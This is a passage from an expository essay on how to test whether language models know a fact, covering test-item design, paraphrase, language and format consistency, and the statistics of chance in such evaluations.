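The inference item should be "Had any woman flown in space before 1970?" because Tereshkova was the only woman who had flown by then. With 1983 as the cutoff, the item would catch a model that confused Tereshkova with Sally Ride, who became the first American woman in space that year, because the model would say no. But Savitskaya flew in August 1982, so a model that knew about her and had never heard of Tereshkova would say yes and get credit for a fact it lacked. Even with the 1970 cutoff, the item depends on a date that the original sentence does not give, so the sheet also includes a question about the year.

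The two true-or-false statements differ only by the word "not". A model that responds to familiar names and phrases but ignores that word will accept both, so the tester should count the pair as correct only if both answers are right.

Savitskaya made the first spacewalk by a woman in 1984. A model that has merely linked "first woman" and "space" with Tereshkova's name will probably give that name here too. Like social class and career aims in the anxiety example, the control separates the claim from a rival explanation. A model can know who flew first and be wrong about spacewalks, so failing the control does not show that it lacks the fact. But if it answers "Tereshkova" to both questions, its right answer to the first is much weaker evidence that it knows the fact.

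### Which relations belong to the meaning of "know"

Suppose a woman tells you that Tereshkova was the first woman in space, and a minute later denies that the first woman in space was Tereshkova. You would probably conclude that she had not understood one of the sentences. Now suppose she can tell you what Tereshkova did but can't come up with the name when asked who the first woman in space was. This happens to everyone, and few people would say she didn't know the fact, especially if she recognised the name as soon as she heard it.

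Knowing the fact includes agreeing with the reversed statement. We also expect a person or model that knows the fact to produce the name from the description, but this does not always happen. Berglund and colleagues know of no human failure as complete as the one in their fine-tuned models, but they note that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards and that psychologists have often found backward recall harder.

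Other relations divide in a similar way. Accepting the statement, rejecting its denial and understanding a plain rewording are part of what knowing a fact means. So is drawing the most immediate conclusions, such as that no woman went to space before Tereshkova. Working out that a woman had flown before 1970 is an empirical expectation, because a person may know who was first without knowing when. Coping with a change of setting is another. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) mentions work in cognitive science showing that people's access to a memory depends on how well the question matches the way they learned the material.

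If a model fails a sound item that tests part of what knowing the fact means, the failure counts directly against the claim that it knows the fact. An empirical expectation needs a rate, the $p$ in Cronbach and Meehl's formula, which is most naturally compared with the rate for people. If one in ten people who could say what Tereshkova did were unable to name her from the description, a single failure by a model would be weak evidence. If the model failed the same kind of item on most of the facts it could otherwise state, saying that it "knows" something would predict less than it does for a person.

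Cronbach and Meehl would not draw this line sharply, since they think the whole network gives a construct its meaning. Freiesleben adds that researchers with different networks for reasoning have different conceptions of reasoning. By the same argument, anyone who drops the reverse question from the list of predictions has changed what "know" means in their results. This is a good reason to mark beforehand whether each relation is part of what "know" means or only something we expect of a knower. It doesn't justify treating all the relations alike, because then a person who couldn't recall a name would count as not knowing the fact.

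### Three readings of a failed prediction

A model might name Tereshkova when asked who the first woman in space was, and then say that no woman had flown in space before 1970.

The model may lack the fact. Perhaps it has learned only that the name follows a certain phrase, and nothing that links the name to a woman going into space. Calderon and colleagues would add that the model may have encoded the fact but be unable to retrieve it.

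The test item may also be flawed. If the model gives the wrong year for Tereshkova's flight, failing an inference that depends on that year is no evidence about whether it knows who was first. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. If students get a mathematics test wrong because they misread the questions, their low scores don't show that they can't do the mathematics. A tester can look for similar misreadings in a model's written reasoning, though that text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

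Or the network may be wrong, and knowing who was first may not predict correct answers about dates, in models or in people.

Cronbach and Meehl give a slightly different list of explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the attribute, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed. They were judging a test, so they did not need to include the possibility that a particular person was not anxious. Someone testing whether a model knows a single fact is likely to think first that it does not, but Freiesleben recommends doubting the benchmark first in most cases, because machine-learning researchers are only beginning to develop careful ways of checking their benchmarks.

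A tester can't tell from one failure which explanation is right, but can find out by comparing results for other facts. If the model answers similar questions correctly about Yuri Gagarin and Neil Armstrong, the problem is probably specific to Tereshkova. If it gets the dates right but fails such inferences for nearly every historical first, the tester should suspect the kind of item or the predicted relation. If people who pass the rest of the sheet also fail the item, the item needs rewriting.

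Developers will be tempted to drop questions the model failed. If they drop reverse questions after seeing the results, they should try the shorter list on facts that played no part in the decision. Cronbach and Meehl likewise allow researchers to revise a network only if they then test the new version on fresh data. They write that a researcher may privately conclude "so much the worse for the theory", but that "this way lies delusion" unless the research continues with a better theory.

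### What makes an item sound

A good item has one right answer. "Who is Valentina Tereshkova?" has many, because she has been a cosmonaut, a major general and a member of the Russian parliament. Even the direct question on the sheet has more than one, since she was also the first woman to orbit the Earth. Names are easier to mark than descriptions. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored better at reproducing names than descriptions, and they attribute part of the gap to their exact-match marking. So a difference between direct and reverse scores may come partly from the marking.

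The answer should also stay the same over time. Tereshkova will always be the first woman in space, but the number of women who have been there was 105 in April 2025 and rises with new crews. A model may give the number that was correct when its training text was written, and the tester will mark it wrong.

Models guess the right answer to multiple-choice questions more often than one might expect. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is all public. They wrote multiple-choice questions about events that took place after the models' release. They then removed the answer choices, put each question to three models 11 times, and kept only those that all three got wrong every time. When the models could choose from a list, the smallest still picked the right answer about a third of the time, and the largest about 44 percent of the time.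 They could not have learned the answers in training, so they must have relied on luck or on ruling out less plausible options.

Open questions are safer for this reason. When a tester needs fixed options, Elhelo and colleagues show how to make guessing less effective. They moved the correct answer through every position in the list and paired each true statement with a false one, so a model could not do well by always choosing option A or always answering "true".

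Finally, a rewording has to keep the meaning. "Who was the first female cosmonaut?" could change the meaning of the reverse question, because it could refer to the first woman chosen for training, and Tereshkova joined the Soviet programme as one of a group of women. "Which Soviet cosmonaut was the first woman to travel to space?" keeps the meaning but adds a clue that makes the question easier. Someone other than the author should check every item for other defensible answers.

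### Why a famous fact is weak evidence

A model could get everything on the Tereshkova sheet right and still give the tester less evidence than the score suggests, because it may have learned each answer separately. Encyclopedias, school materials and quizzes describe her flight in many wordings, so the model may have seen nearly every item together with its answer. Berglund and colleagues point out that both orders of a fact often occur in the same document. For example, a passage may report that Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space and begin its next sentence with "As the first woman in space". Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to a claim that has made many different predictions successfully, because rival explanations can rarely account for them all. Here, though, separate learning could account for every correct answer.

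Elhelo and colleagues looked for signs of it by following two OLMo 3 models through training, using copies that the developers had saved along the way. They took 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. They asked about each in six formats, including open questions, sentences with a gap, multiple choice and true-or-false statements, with ten wordings for each format. If every format drew on one store of facts, a fact that a model could already give in one format should also appear in any other format that the model had learned to handle. For a fact $f$ and a format $t$, that means

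$$E(f,t)\le\max\big(E(f,\bar t),\,E(\cdot,t)\big).$$

$E(f,t)$ is the point in training at which the model first reliably gives fact $f$ in format $t$, and $E(f,\bar t)$ is the point at which it first does so in any other format. $E(\cdot,t)$ is the point at which it can handle format $t$ for at least a quarter of the facts.

The model with 7 billion weights missed this deadline in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 cases that could test it, and the model with 32 billion missed it in 50.3 percent. These figures depend on how much probability the right answer must have to count as reliable. With a stricter threshold, which left fewer cases to test, the larger model's figure fell to 33.5 percent. As Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge, the cases in which the fact appeared on time do not prove that there is a common store, since a model may learn the same fact twice and happen to do so early enough.

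A right answer to an open question predicts more about a model's other answers than a right answer to a multiple-choice question. When a model could already produce a fact, for example in answer to an open question, the fact appeared on time in another format in 40 to 90 percent of cases. When the model could only pick the fact out from options or judge it true or false, the range was 3 to 42 percent. Both ranges exclude true-or-false statements as the target format.

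Elhelo and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model responsible for each fact in each format, this time in OLMo 2 and Google's Gemma 2. For official languages in the smallest OLMo 2, switching off the components for one format cut accuracy in that format by 29 to 89 percent. It cut accuracy by no more than 8 percent for the same fact in other formats, or for other facts in the same format. These results do not show that formats share no components, because the search favoured components that affected only one format. They also cover only facts that the models already answered well. Still, they are evidence against each fact being stored in one place. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they could partly make up for the loss of one format's components, apparently by using those of other formats. A tester who wants to know whether a model has learned its answers separately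 should therefore run the sheet both with and without thinking.

One way around the problem is to test invented facts. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on sentences such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", in one order only. They knew exactly which forms each model had seen, so a right answer in any other form would have to come from that sentence or from a guess. They call their results on real celebrities tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training text. But tests on invented facts show what a model can do with a sentence it saw in a short round of fine-tuning, and it may handle facts from pre-training differently.

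Obscure real facts are a compromise. Ye and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training text for the names of people, places and other things, and picked those that appeared exactly once. A model is unlikely to have seen a fact about one of them in five different forms, but it may not have learned the fact at all. Few other developers publish their training text, so testers usually have to guess how obscure a fact is.

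A tester who has to ask about Tereshkova can at least ask questions that probably nobody has written down, such as whether the first woman in space was alive when the Second World War began. She was, since she was born in 1937. But stranger questions require a model to know more other facts, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence that it doesn't know who the first woman in space was.

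## Asking the same question in different words

Answering a reworded question requires no extra fact, unlike answering the inference questions on the Tereshkova sheet. Anyone who understands English and can answer "What is the capital of France?" can also answer "Which city is France's capital?", so a model that gets only one of them right fails a test that is part of what "know" means. The test is easy to run on thousands of facts because another language model can write the rewordings.

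### ParaRel

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, started from LAMA, which has one handwritten template for each relation. They collected other templates with the same meaning from an earlier automatic collection and from Wikipedia sentences, and wrote some themselves. The resulting set, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 for each. Two of them produce "*Homeland* originally aired on" and "*Homeland* premiered on". Graduate students compared a sample of the new templates with LAMA's and agreed that 95.5 percent had the same meaning.

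Elazar and colleagues tested BERT and several similar models on the 31 relations that allow only one right object. A model chose only among objects that occur with the relation in the data, such as places for a birthplace, which is easier than ranking LAMA's 21,000 words. They measured consistency as the share of pairs of wordings to which a model gave the same answer, right or wrong. The most consistent model, BERT-large, reached 61.1 percent.

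BERT-large completed LAMA's own template correctly for 48.1 percent of facts. It completed at least one template correctly for 65.7 percent (any-wording accuracy) and all of them for 29.5 percent (every-wording accuracy). Testing with only LAMA's template therefore counted BERT-large as correct on many facts that it could not state in every wording, and as incorrect on others that it could state in some.

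ParaRel had faults that made models look less consistent than they were. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) found that ParaRel listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD games console. The options for "born in" included both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model could give two true answers and be counted as inconsistent. Some templates also produced odd English, such as "died at Edinburgh", and every model examined was sensitive to such wording.

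Hagström and colleagues removed the duplicate entries and tested LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. The version with 65 billion weights did only slightly better than the version with 7 billion, though it was nine times as large. It gave the same answer to both wordings in 71 percent of pairs, compared with 67 percent for the smaller model, and got 43 percent of facts right in every wording, compared with 36 percent. Its accuracy on LAMA's own templates was 75 percent.

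### Thirteen chat models

The models tested on ParaRel choose a word to fill a gap, whereas people ask chat models questions and get sentences back. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 chat models. For factual knowledge, they sampled 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short questions with a single answer, and 511 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They also used two sets of mathematics problems.

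Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings, prompting it each time to make one kind of change, such as reordering the clauses or using a more formal tone, while keeping the meaning. They discarded any rewording that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining pair asked for the same thing, and a second, smaller model checked that each question implied the other. Five people looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the procedure on 96.9 percent of those from SimpleQA and 98.0 percent of those from TruthfulQA.

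The models answered using greedy (deterministic) decoding. Four of the 13 models also served as judges and marked each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Faghih and colleagues accepted a mark only if at least three of the four judges agreed, including both OpenAI models.

On all four sets of questions, average accuracy over the rewordings usually differed from accuracy on the original wording by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. Marks on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23 percent of questions, the mark for the original wording differed from the most common mark across the rewordings, and up to 47 percent of questions received at least two different marks across their wordings. Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion weights, from Alibaba, scored 16.9 percent on TruthfulQA both on the original wording and by majority vote. The two marks differed for 23 percent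 of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

An unchanged total score is poor evidence that wording doesn't matter, because changes in individual answers can cancel out. Calderon and colleagues found no effect of phrasing, but they compared distributions of scores rather than answers about single facts. Model rankings may stay the same after rewording for the same reason.

The any-wording and every-wording figures are further apart than the averages would lead one to expect:

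| Questions and model | Original wording (%) | Average over rewordings (%) | At least one wording (%) | Every wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 49.2 | 25.0 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 19.8 | 17.4 | 31.0 | 7.6 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 2.1 |
| SimpleQA, Qwen-3 32B | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 1.6 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 |
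| TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 69.0 | 29.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 75.5 | 44.1 |

A developer could truthfully claim either that GPT-4.1 knows half of these SimpleQA facts or that it knows a quarter of them. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The mathematics results need more caution because the paper's tables give two different figures for GPT-4.1's every-wording accuracy on one of the sets, 70.0 percent and 87.2 percent.

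Qwen-3 1.7B gave conflicting answers to 47 percent of its SimpleQA questions, but it answered only 2.4 percent of them correctly in any wording. Nearly all the conflicts were between a wrong answer and no answer, so they are little evidence of which facts it knows. Comparing marks also misses some changes, because two different wrong answers both count as incorrect. When Llama-3 8B answered two rewordings of a problem from the mathematics set GSM8K, its answers were marked differently about 17 percent of the time, but it gave different numbers about 29 percent of the time.

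### How much of this is chance

Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of answering a question correctly, however it is worded, and a tester asks it in five wordings. The chances of five right answers and of at least one are

$$0.8^5\approx 0.33 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.2^5\approx 0.9997.$$

If every question in the test were like this, every-wording accuracy would be about 33 percent and any-wording accuracy about 99.97 percent. Wording would not cause this gap, since asking one wording five times would produce the same result. A tester who missed this might conclude that the model could recall most of its knowledge only under particular phrasings. Before attributing any inconsistency to wording, the tester needs to know how often the model's answers vary when the wording stays the same.

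Deterministic decoding removes most, but not all, of this chance variation. It also keeps the tester from seeing in the answers how close the model came to answering differently. If a model barely prefers the right answer, as BERT-large barely preferred the wrong birthplace for Conti, almost any change to the prompt may reverse that preference, and the tester then records a failure under rewording.

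Psychologists measure test-retest reliability by giving people the same test twice, and parallel-forms reliability by giving them two versions that should be equivalent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) classes models' sensitivity to superficial changes in a prompt as a failure of parallel-forms reliability. Without measuring test-retest reliability too, researchers can't tell how much of the inconsistency comes from those changes.

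The same group supplied the missing baseline in October in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They asked four models each question in seven wordings and took five samples per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1 percent of questions right, so its answers had little room to differ. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2 percent of the time when it changed.

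The difference between those two rates has a simple meaning. Let $p_i$ be the chance of a right answer to wording $i$. Two answers to wordings $i$ and $j$ disagree with probability $p_i(1-p_j)+p_j(1-p_i)$, while two answers to wording $i$ alone disagree with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Subtracting the average of the two same-wording rates leaves

$$p_i(1-p_j)+p_j(1-p_i)-\big[p_i(1-p_i)+p_j(1-p_j)\big]=(p_i-p_j)^2.$$

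For Qwen-3 8B the excess is 10.6 points, so its chances of success on two wordings of the same TruthfulQA question differed by about 0.33 (root mean square). Wording probably makes no difference for many questions, in which case the gap must be larger for some of the others. Wording does affect the model's success, but more than a third of the disagreement would have appeared even if wording had no effect.

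The follow-up also tried deterministic decoding. Repeated runs of one wording still differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases, because the software that runs the models is not perfectly repeatable. Different wordings differed in up to 16.4 percent of cases. With sampling, asking five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

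Any-wording and every-wording accuracy also depend on how many wordings a tester uses. Each extra wording gives the model another chance to be right once and another chance to slip, so a study with twenty wordings will report a wider gap than one with five, even for the same model. Faghih and colleagues deal with this by calculating what would happen with five wordings drawn at random from those they have. If a model answers six of eight wordings correctly, the chance that all five are right is

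$$\binom{6}{5}\Big/\binom{8}{5}=\frac{6}{56}\approx 0.11,$$

and at least one is certain to be right, because there are only two wrong answers to draw. A tester comparing two models, or two published studies, should put both on the same number of wordings in this way.

### Choosing questions on which a model wavered

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, made a closed-book test from multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics. A Google model and an Anthropic model each reworded every question, giving three wordings including the original. Choi gave Llama-3.1 8B each wording with the options in eight different orders, and counted the wording as a success only if all eight answers were right. The final test contains only questions for which one or two of the three wordings were successes.

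This selection makes RoParQ unsuitable for estimating how common inconsistency is. Choi kept 3,134 of the 13,068 general-knowledge questions that reached this stage, or 24 percent, but that figure describes one model under a strict rule. Suppose Llama had a 0.95 chance of a right answer for each order of the options, independent of the wording and of the other orders. It would answer a wording correctly in all eight orders with probability $0.95^8\approx0.66$, and would do so for one or two of the three wordings 67 percent of the time. Real errors cluster on hard questions, so chance would account for fewer cases than this. But a question could still enter RoParQ because of a single wrong answer on one order of its options.

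Choi measured inconsistency by how much a model's accuracy varied between the three wordings of a question. On general knowledge, the average standard deviation, converted from the published logarithms, was about 22 points for Llama-3.1 8B, the least consistent of the ten models, and 9 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent. The test consisted of questions that Llama-3.1 8B had answered inconsistently, so its result is unsurprising. The comparison between the other nine models is fairer because Choi did not choose the questions for their failures. Within the Llama family, larger models were more consistent, as they had been among the LLaMA models on ParaRel.

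### Whether the meaning has changed

A few bad rewordings can greatly lower every-wording accuracy, even though Faghih and colleagues' human check looks reassuring. Suppose 3 percent of the accepted rewordings ask for something slightly different. With eight rewordings for each question, the chance that at least one has drifted is $1-0.97^8$, or about 22 percent. A model that knew every fact could therefore fail on up to 22 percent of the questions, though the share would be smaller in practice because a drifted question sometimes has the same answer.

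Faghih and colleagues tested how much drift in meaning mattered on GSM8K by adding GPT-5 as a second judge and keeping only rewordings that both judges accepted. They concluded that their findings held, which was true for the weaker models. Llama-3 8B's mark for the original wording differed from its majority mark on 13.7 percent of problems before the change and 13.1 percent after. But the rate fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of that fall may come from having fewer rewordings left. Still, drift in meaning may explain a good part of the small inconsistency in strong models, so testers should read more of the rewordings themselves when the model is good.

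A tester can avoid drift in meaning by changing very little, but then the test becomes easy. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, compared several models at rewording TruthfulQA questions. A judge model accepted 98.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's rewordings, but only 5 percent counted as highly varied. Yu and colleagues then trained a small model to write rewordings that would make another model fail, rewarding it only for rewordings the judge accepted. The judge accepted 87.5 percent of this model's rewordings, and 80 percent were highly varied.

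Yu and colleagues trained a small model to reword questions so that other models would get them wrong. They tested it on questions that a model had answered correctly in the original wording, and counted a failure only if a judge accepted that the rewording kept the meaning. Of the 5,437 questions from the SimpleQuestions set that GPT-5 had answered correctly, it got 9.9 percent wrong after one rewording and 26.0 percent wrong in at least one of five. For a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, these rates were 40.1 and 86.7 percent. Ordinary users would presumably see fewer failures, since they are not trying to cause them. Some of the original correct answers were also lucky, so GPT-5 would probably have missed some of the 5,437 questions if it had been asked them again in the same words. And because the small model was trained against one judge, it may have learned to change the meaning in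 ways that this judge overlooks.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can lead a model to phrase a right answer differently, and strict marking can then reject it. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from rigid answer matching and similar scoring methods. That sensitivity shrank substantially when a language model judged the answers. *The Wording Effect* (2026) attributes each change in score to the kind of rewording that produced it, which makes it easier to spot a kind that regularly changes the question's meaning.

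### Giving the same wrong answer every time

Elazar and colleagues included a baseline in ParaRel that, like the one for LAMA, always answered with the relation's most common object. It was perfectly consistent, more so than any of the language models, but was correct on 23.1 percent of facts. BERT-large was also sometimes consistent without knowing the answer. Among the facts it never completed correctly in any wording, it still gave the same wrong answer for 48 percent of pairs of wordings.

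A model can also appear consistent by declining to answer. Llama-3.1 8B gave conflicting responses to only 4.2 percent of SimpleQA questions, the lowest rate of the 13 models, because it declined to answer about 96 percent of the time. On RoParQ's mathematics questions, Mistral 7B had a better consistency score than Llama-3.1 8B, although its accuracy was 34 percent and Llama's was 74 percent. When Choi fine-tuned Llama to restate each question before answering, its consistency on mathematics improved but its accuracy fell from 74 to 69 percent.

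A model that gives the same false answer in every wording may have a stable belief, in Fierro and colleagues' sense of the word. Models are likely to do this with popular misconceptions, which appear in training text in many forms. A stable false belief isn't knowledge, but a consistency score alone will not distinguish the two. Every-wording accuracy does, because it requires the answers to be right.

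### One right answer among many

Faghih and colleagues treat any-wording accuracy as an approximate upper limit on what a model knows. They argue that a model giving free-form answers is very unlikely to be right by chance. For example, a model that knew only that the capital of France is a city would have thousands of cities to choose from.

Models rarely guess blindly, because a name, a nationality or a date in the question can narrow the likely answers to a handful. Each rewording also gives the model another attempt. If it has a 1 percent chance of guessing correctly each time, and the guesses are independent, it will be right at least once in eight attempts 8 percent of the time. With a 10 percent chance, it will be right at least once 57 percent of the time. Guesses may be especially likely to succeed on TruthfulQA, since a question about a common misconception often has only two answers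 that anyone would think of.

Of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 failed in the original wording, it answered 20.4 percent correctly in at least one rewording, but only 7.2 percent by majority vote. So in most of the apparent recoveries, the right answer was not the majority answer. Some of these facts may be encoded but hard to reach, and others may be lucky guesses. We can't tell which are which from the counts alone.

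Faghih and colleagues also had models reword a question several ways before answering it, hoping to bring out facts that the original wording had missed. Six of the seven models they tried gave more right answers on a sample of SimpleQA. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent of questions, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent because it declined far fewer questions. Only about one in ten of its additional answers was right, compared with about one in five of its answers before, which looks more like increased guessing than recovered knowledge. GPT-4.1's result is better evidence for their idea, since its right answers rose by 2.4 points and its wrong ones by only 0.2.

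To test a single fact, the tester should look at all the answers, not only at whether one was right. In an example from Hagström and colleagues, a model gives Southampton, London or Edinburgh as the place where the painter Anne Redpath died, depending on the wording. Edinburgh is correct. If a model answers Edinburgh for five of eight wordings and a different city for each of the other three, that is much better evidence that it knows the fact than if it gives eight different cities, one of which is Edinburgh. It would also help to ask the same questions about other Scottish painters who died elsewhere. If the model often answers Edinburgh for them too, its right answer about Redpath may owe more to her nationality than to anything it learned about her death.

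## Changing the language, format and conversation around the question

Suppose a model answers "Edinburgh" however we word the question of where Anne Redpath died. It should still place her death there if the question is in French, in a form with a fixed layout, phrased as a claim to check, or asked by a user who is certain that she died in London. Other changes call for a different answer. The model should say "Scotland" if the user wants the country, and "London" if the user has asked it to speak as a character in a novel who believes that Redpath died there. Testers should decide before testing which changes call for a different answer, because a model that replied "Edinburgh" every time would be following instructions badly.

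### Layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much a model's score depends on details that nobody would expect to matter. They took 53 tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, such as deciding which type of stereotype a short passage contained. For each task they generated ten plausible layouts, which differed in capital letters, in the punctuation after a label, or in whether the options had letters or Roman numerals. If $p_i$ is one of these layouts, the spread for a task is

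$$\text{spread}=\max_i \text{acc}(p_i)-\min_i \text{acc}(p_i).$$

The median spread was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for the version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights. Layouts also changed which model scored higher. In 14 percent of the cases where one layout put either the 13-billion or the 70-billion version ahead by at least 2 points, another layout reversed the order by at least as much.

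These tasks did not test recall of facts, and the scoring may have exaggerated the effect. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities that a model gave to the permitted answers, a method that *Flaw or Artifact?* later found unreliable. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across 12 prompt templates when scored this way, but only half a point when a language model judged the written answers. People also marked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions under all 12 templates, and the mark never changed for 88 percent of the questions. Many of those were probably marked wrong all 12 times, since even the larger GPT-4.1 answered fewer than half of Faghih and colleagues' SimpleQA questions correctly.

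A model can also know the answer but give it in a form that the marking program cannot read. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put seven sets of questions to four models using five templates, one of which required the answer in JSON, a data format. Microsoft's Phi-4 wrapped most of its JSON in code-formatting marks, so the program could read only 2.8 percent of its replies to that template, and its accuracy there was 0.7 percent. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst templates for each set of questions averaged 76 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 points for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Mehta also cut replies off after 24 tokens, which left little room to answer when the template asked for reasoning first.

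Stronger models are often less sensitive to layout, but a larger model is not always less sensitive than a smaller one. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a comparison in which layout still affected GPT-4, though less than GPT-3.5, and no layout was best for both. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that variation between prompts was slightly greater in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

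A model's answer may reasonably change if the template changes the question, for example by providing a field for the year of death instead of the place. The template may also affect whether the model answers at all. A model told to answer only when certain might decline the question about Redpath, though it would have named Edinburgh without that instruction. The tester should record this as a declined answer, because it is not evidence that the model lacks the fact.

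### Language

In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for facts such as writers' birth years, the cities where companies have their headquarters, and Olympic medallists. They asked in English, German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. GPT-3.5 translated the question templates itself, and native speakers found the translations largely correct. Ohmer and colleagues then counted how often its answer in another language matched its English answer, whether or not either was right.

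They compared this figure with how often GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to the same English question twice. They also worked out how high it could possibly go. If accuracy is $a$ in one language and $b$ in the other, at least $|a-b|$ of the answers must differ, so consistency $C$ has a ceiling:

$$C\le 1-|a-b|.$$

If a model's accuracy is 80 percent in one language and 60 percent in another, its consistency between them cannot exceed 80 percent. GPT-3.5's accuracy on most of these facts was similar in all five languages, so its consistency could have been nearly perfect, but it was below the maximum possible in every language.

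GPT-3.5 did slightly better when the language matched the subject. When asked about Dutch writers in Dutch, it scored almost 4 points above its average for those writers across all the languages. This suggests that it had learned some facts separately in each language. Ohmer and colleagues add that a shared error is better evidence of a single source than a shared right answer, because a model is less likely to learn the same mistake twice than the same truth. GPT-3.5 was less consistent across languages when its English answer was wrong, which again points to separate learning. However, a shared error may also arise because a misconception is popular in both languages, or because a painter's nationality suggests the same wrong city in each.

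For a claim about knowledge, agreement between two wrong answers is beside the point. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) therefore uses a directional measure,

$$1-P(\text{wrong in the other language}\mid\text{right in English}),$$

the share of claims right in English that are still right in translation. Average scores cannot supply this number. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 models the same 3,300 multiple-choice quiz questions in six languages. Average accuracy was 51 percent in English and French, and between 45 and 47 percent in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. From the English and Dutch averages alone, the share of right English answers that remained right in Dutch could be anything from 0 to $45/51\approx 88$ percent.

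Asking about Anne Redpath in French is a fairly easy test, since her name looks the same. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested reasoning models on questions about local knowledge from around the world. After allowing for model strength and question difficulty, they found that a change of script predicted failure better than a change of language did. Giving the models the key names in their original language helped most on questions that crossed scripts. So if a model fails in Russian, the tester should ask again with "Anne Redpath" in Latin letters. If that fixes the answer, the model had trouble connecting the Russian spelling with the painter.

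The right answer to some questions depends on the language they are asked in. Someone who asks in Dutch which number to call for an ambulance probably needs 112, whereas an American needs 911. The place where Redpath died doesn't depend on the language, though a marker should accept "Édimbourg" from a model answering in French.

### Completing, answering and checking

Elhelo and colleagues, who found that OLMo 3 models often learned a fact in one format without being able to give it in another, also tested statistically whether different tasks draw on one stored fact. Suppose every task consults the same store. Then, on their reasoning, the probability of a right answer to fact $f$ in task $t$ should depend on how hard the fact is and how hard the task is, but not on the combination:

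$$\log P(f,t)=\mu+\alpha_f+\beta_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall average, and $\alpha_f$ and $\beta_t$ are adjustments for the fact and the task. If moving from an open question to a sentence with a gap halves the probability for one fact, it should do the same for every fact. Elhelo and colleagues rejected this at every stage of training they checked. In the finished 7-billion-parameter model, the particular combination of fact and task explained 23 percent of the variation.

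This result is weaker evidence of separate stores than it seems, because a model with a single store could fail the same test. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a task that doubles the chance of a right answer for a shaky fact cannot double it for a fact that the model already gets right 80 percent of the time. Elhelo and colleagues also chose the incorrect options in their multiple-choice questions at random, which would make some facts easier to pick out than others.

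Their experiments inside the models are more convincing. They switched components off, and they also replaced the country's name in a question with meaningless letters, then copied in the activity that the chosen components had shown on the intact question. For official languages in the 7-billion version of OLMo 2, this copying restored 69 to 102 percent of the lost accuracy on the task for which they had chosen those components, but did little for the same fact in other tasks. They acknowledge that other components may also contribute to a fact. Still, anyone who edits or removes a fact should check it in several formats, since the change may affect only one of them.

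A tester should expect a model to give consistent answers about where Anne Redpath died, whether it is answering an open question, completing a sentence or checking a claim. A model contradicts itself if it answers "Edinburgh" and then marks "Anne Redpath died in Edinburgh" as false. But picking Edinburgh from a list is easier than producing it, so a model that can only recognize it there has not contradicted itself.

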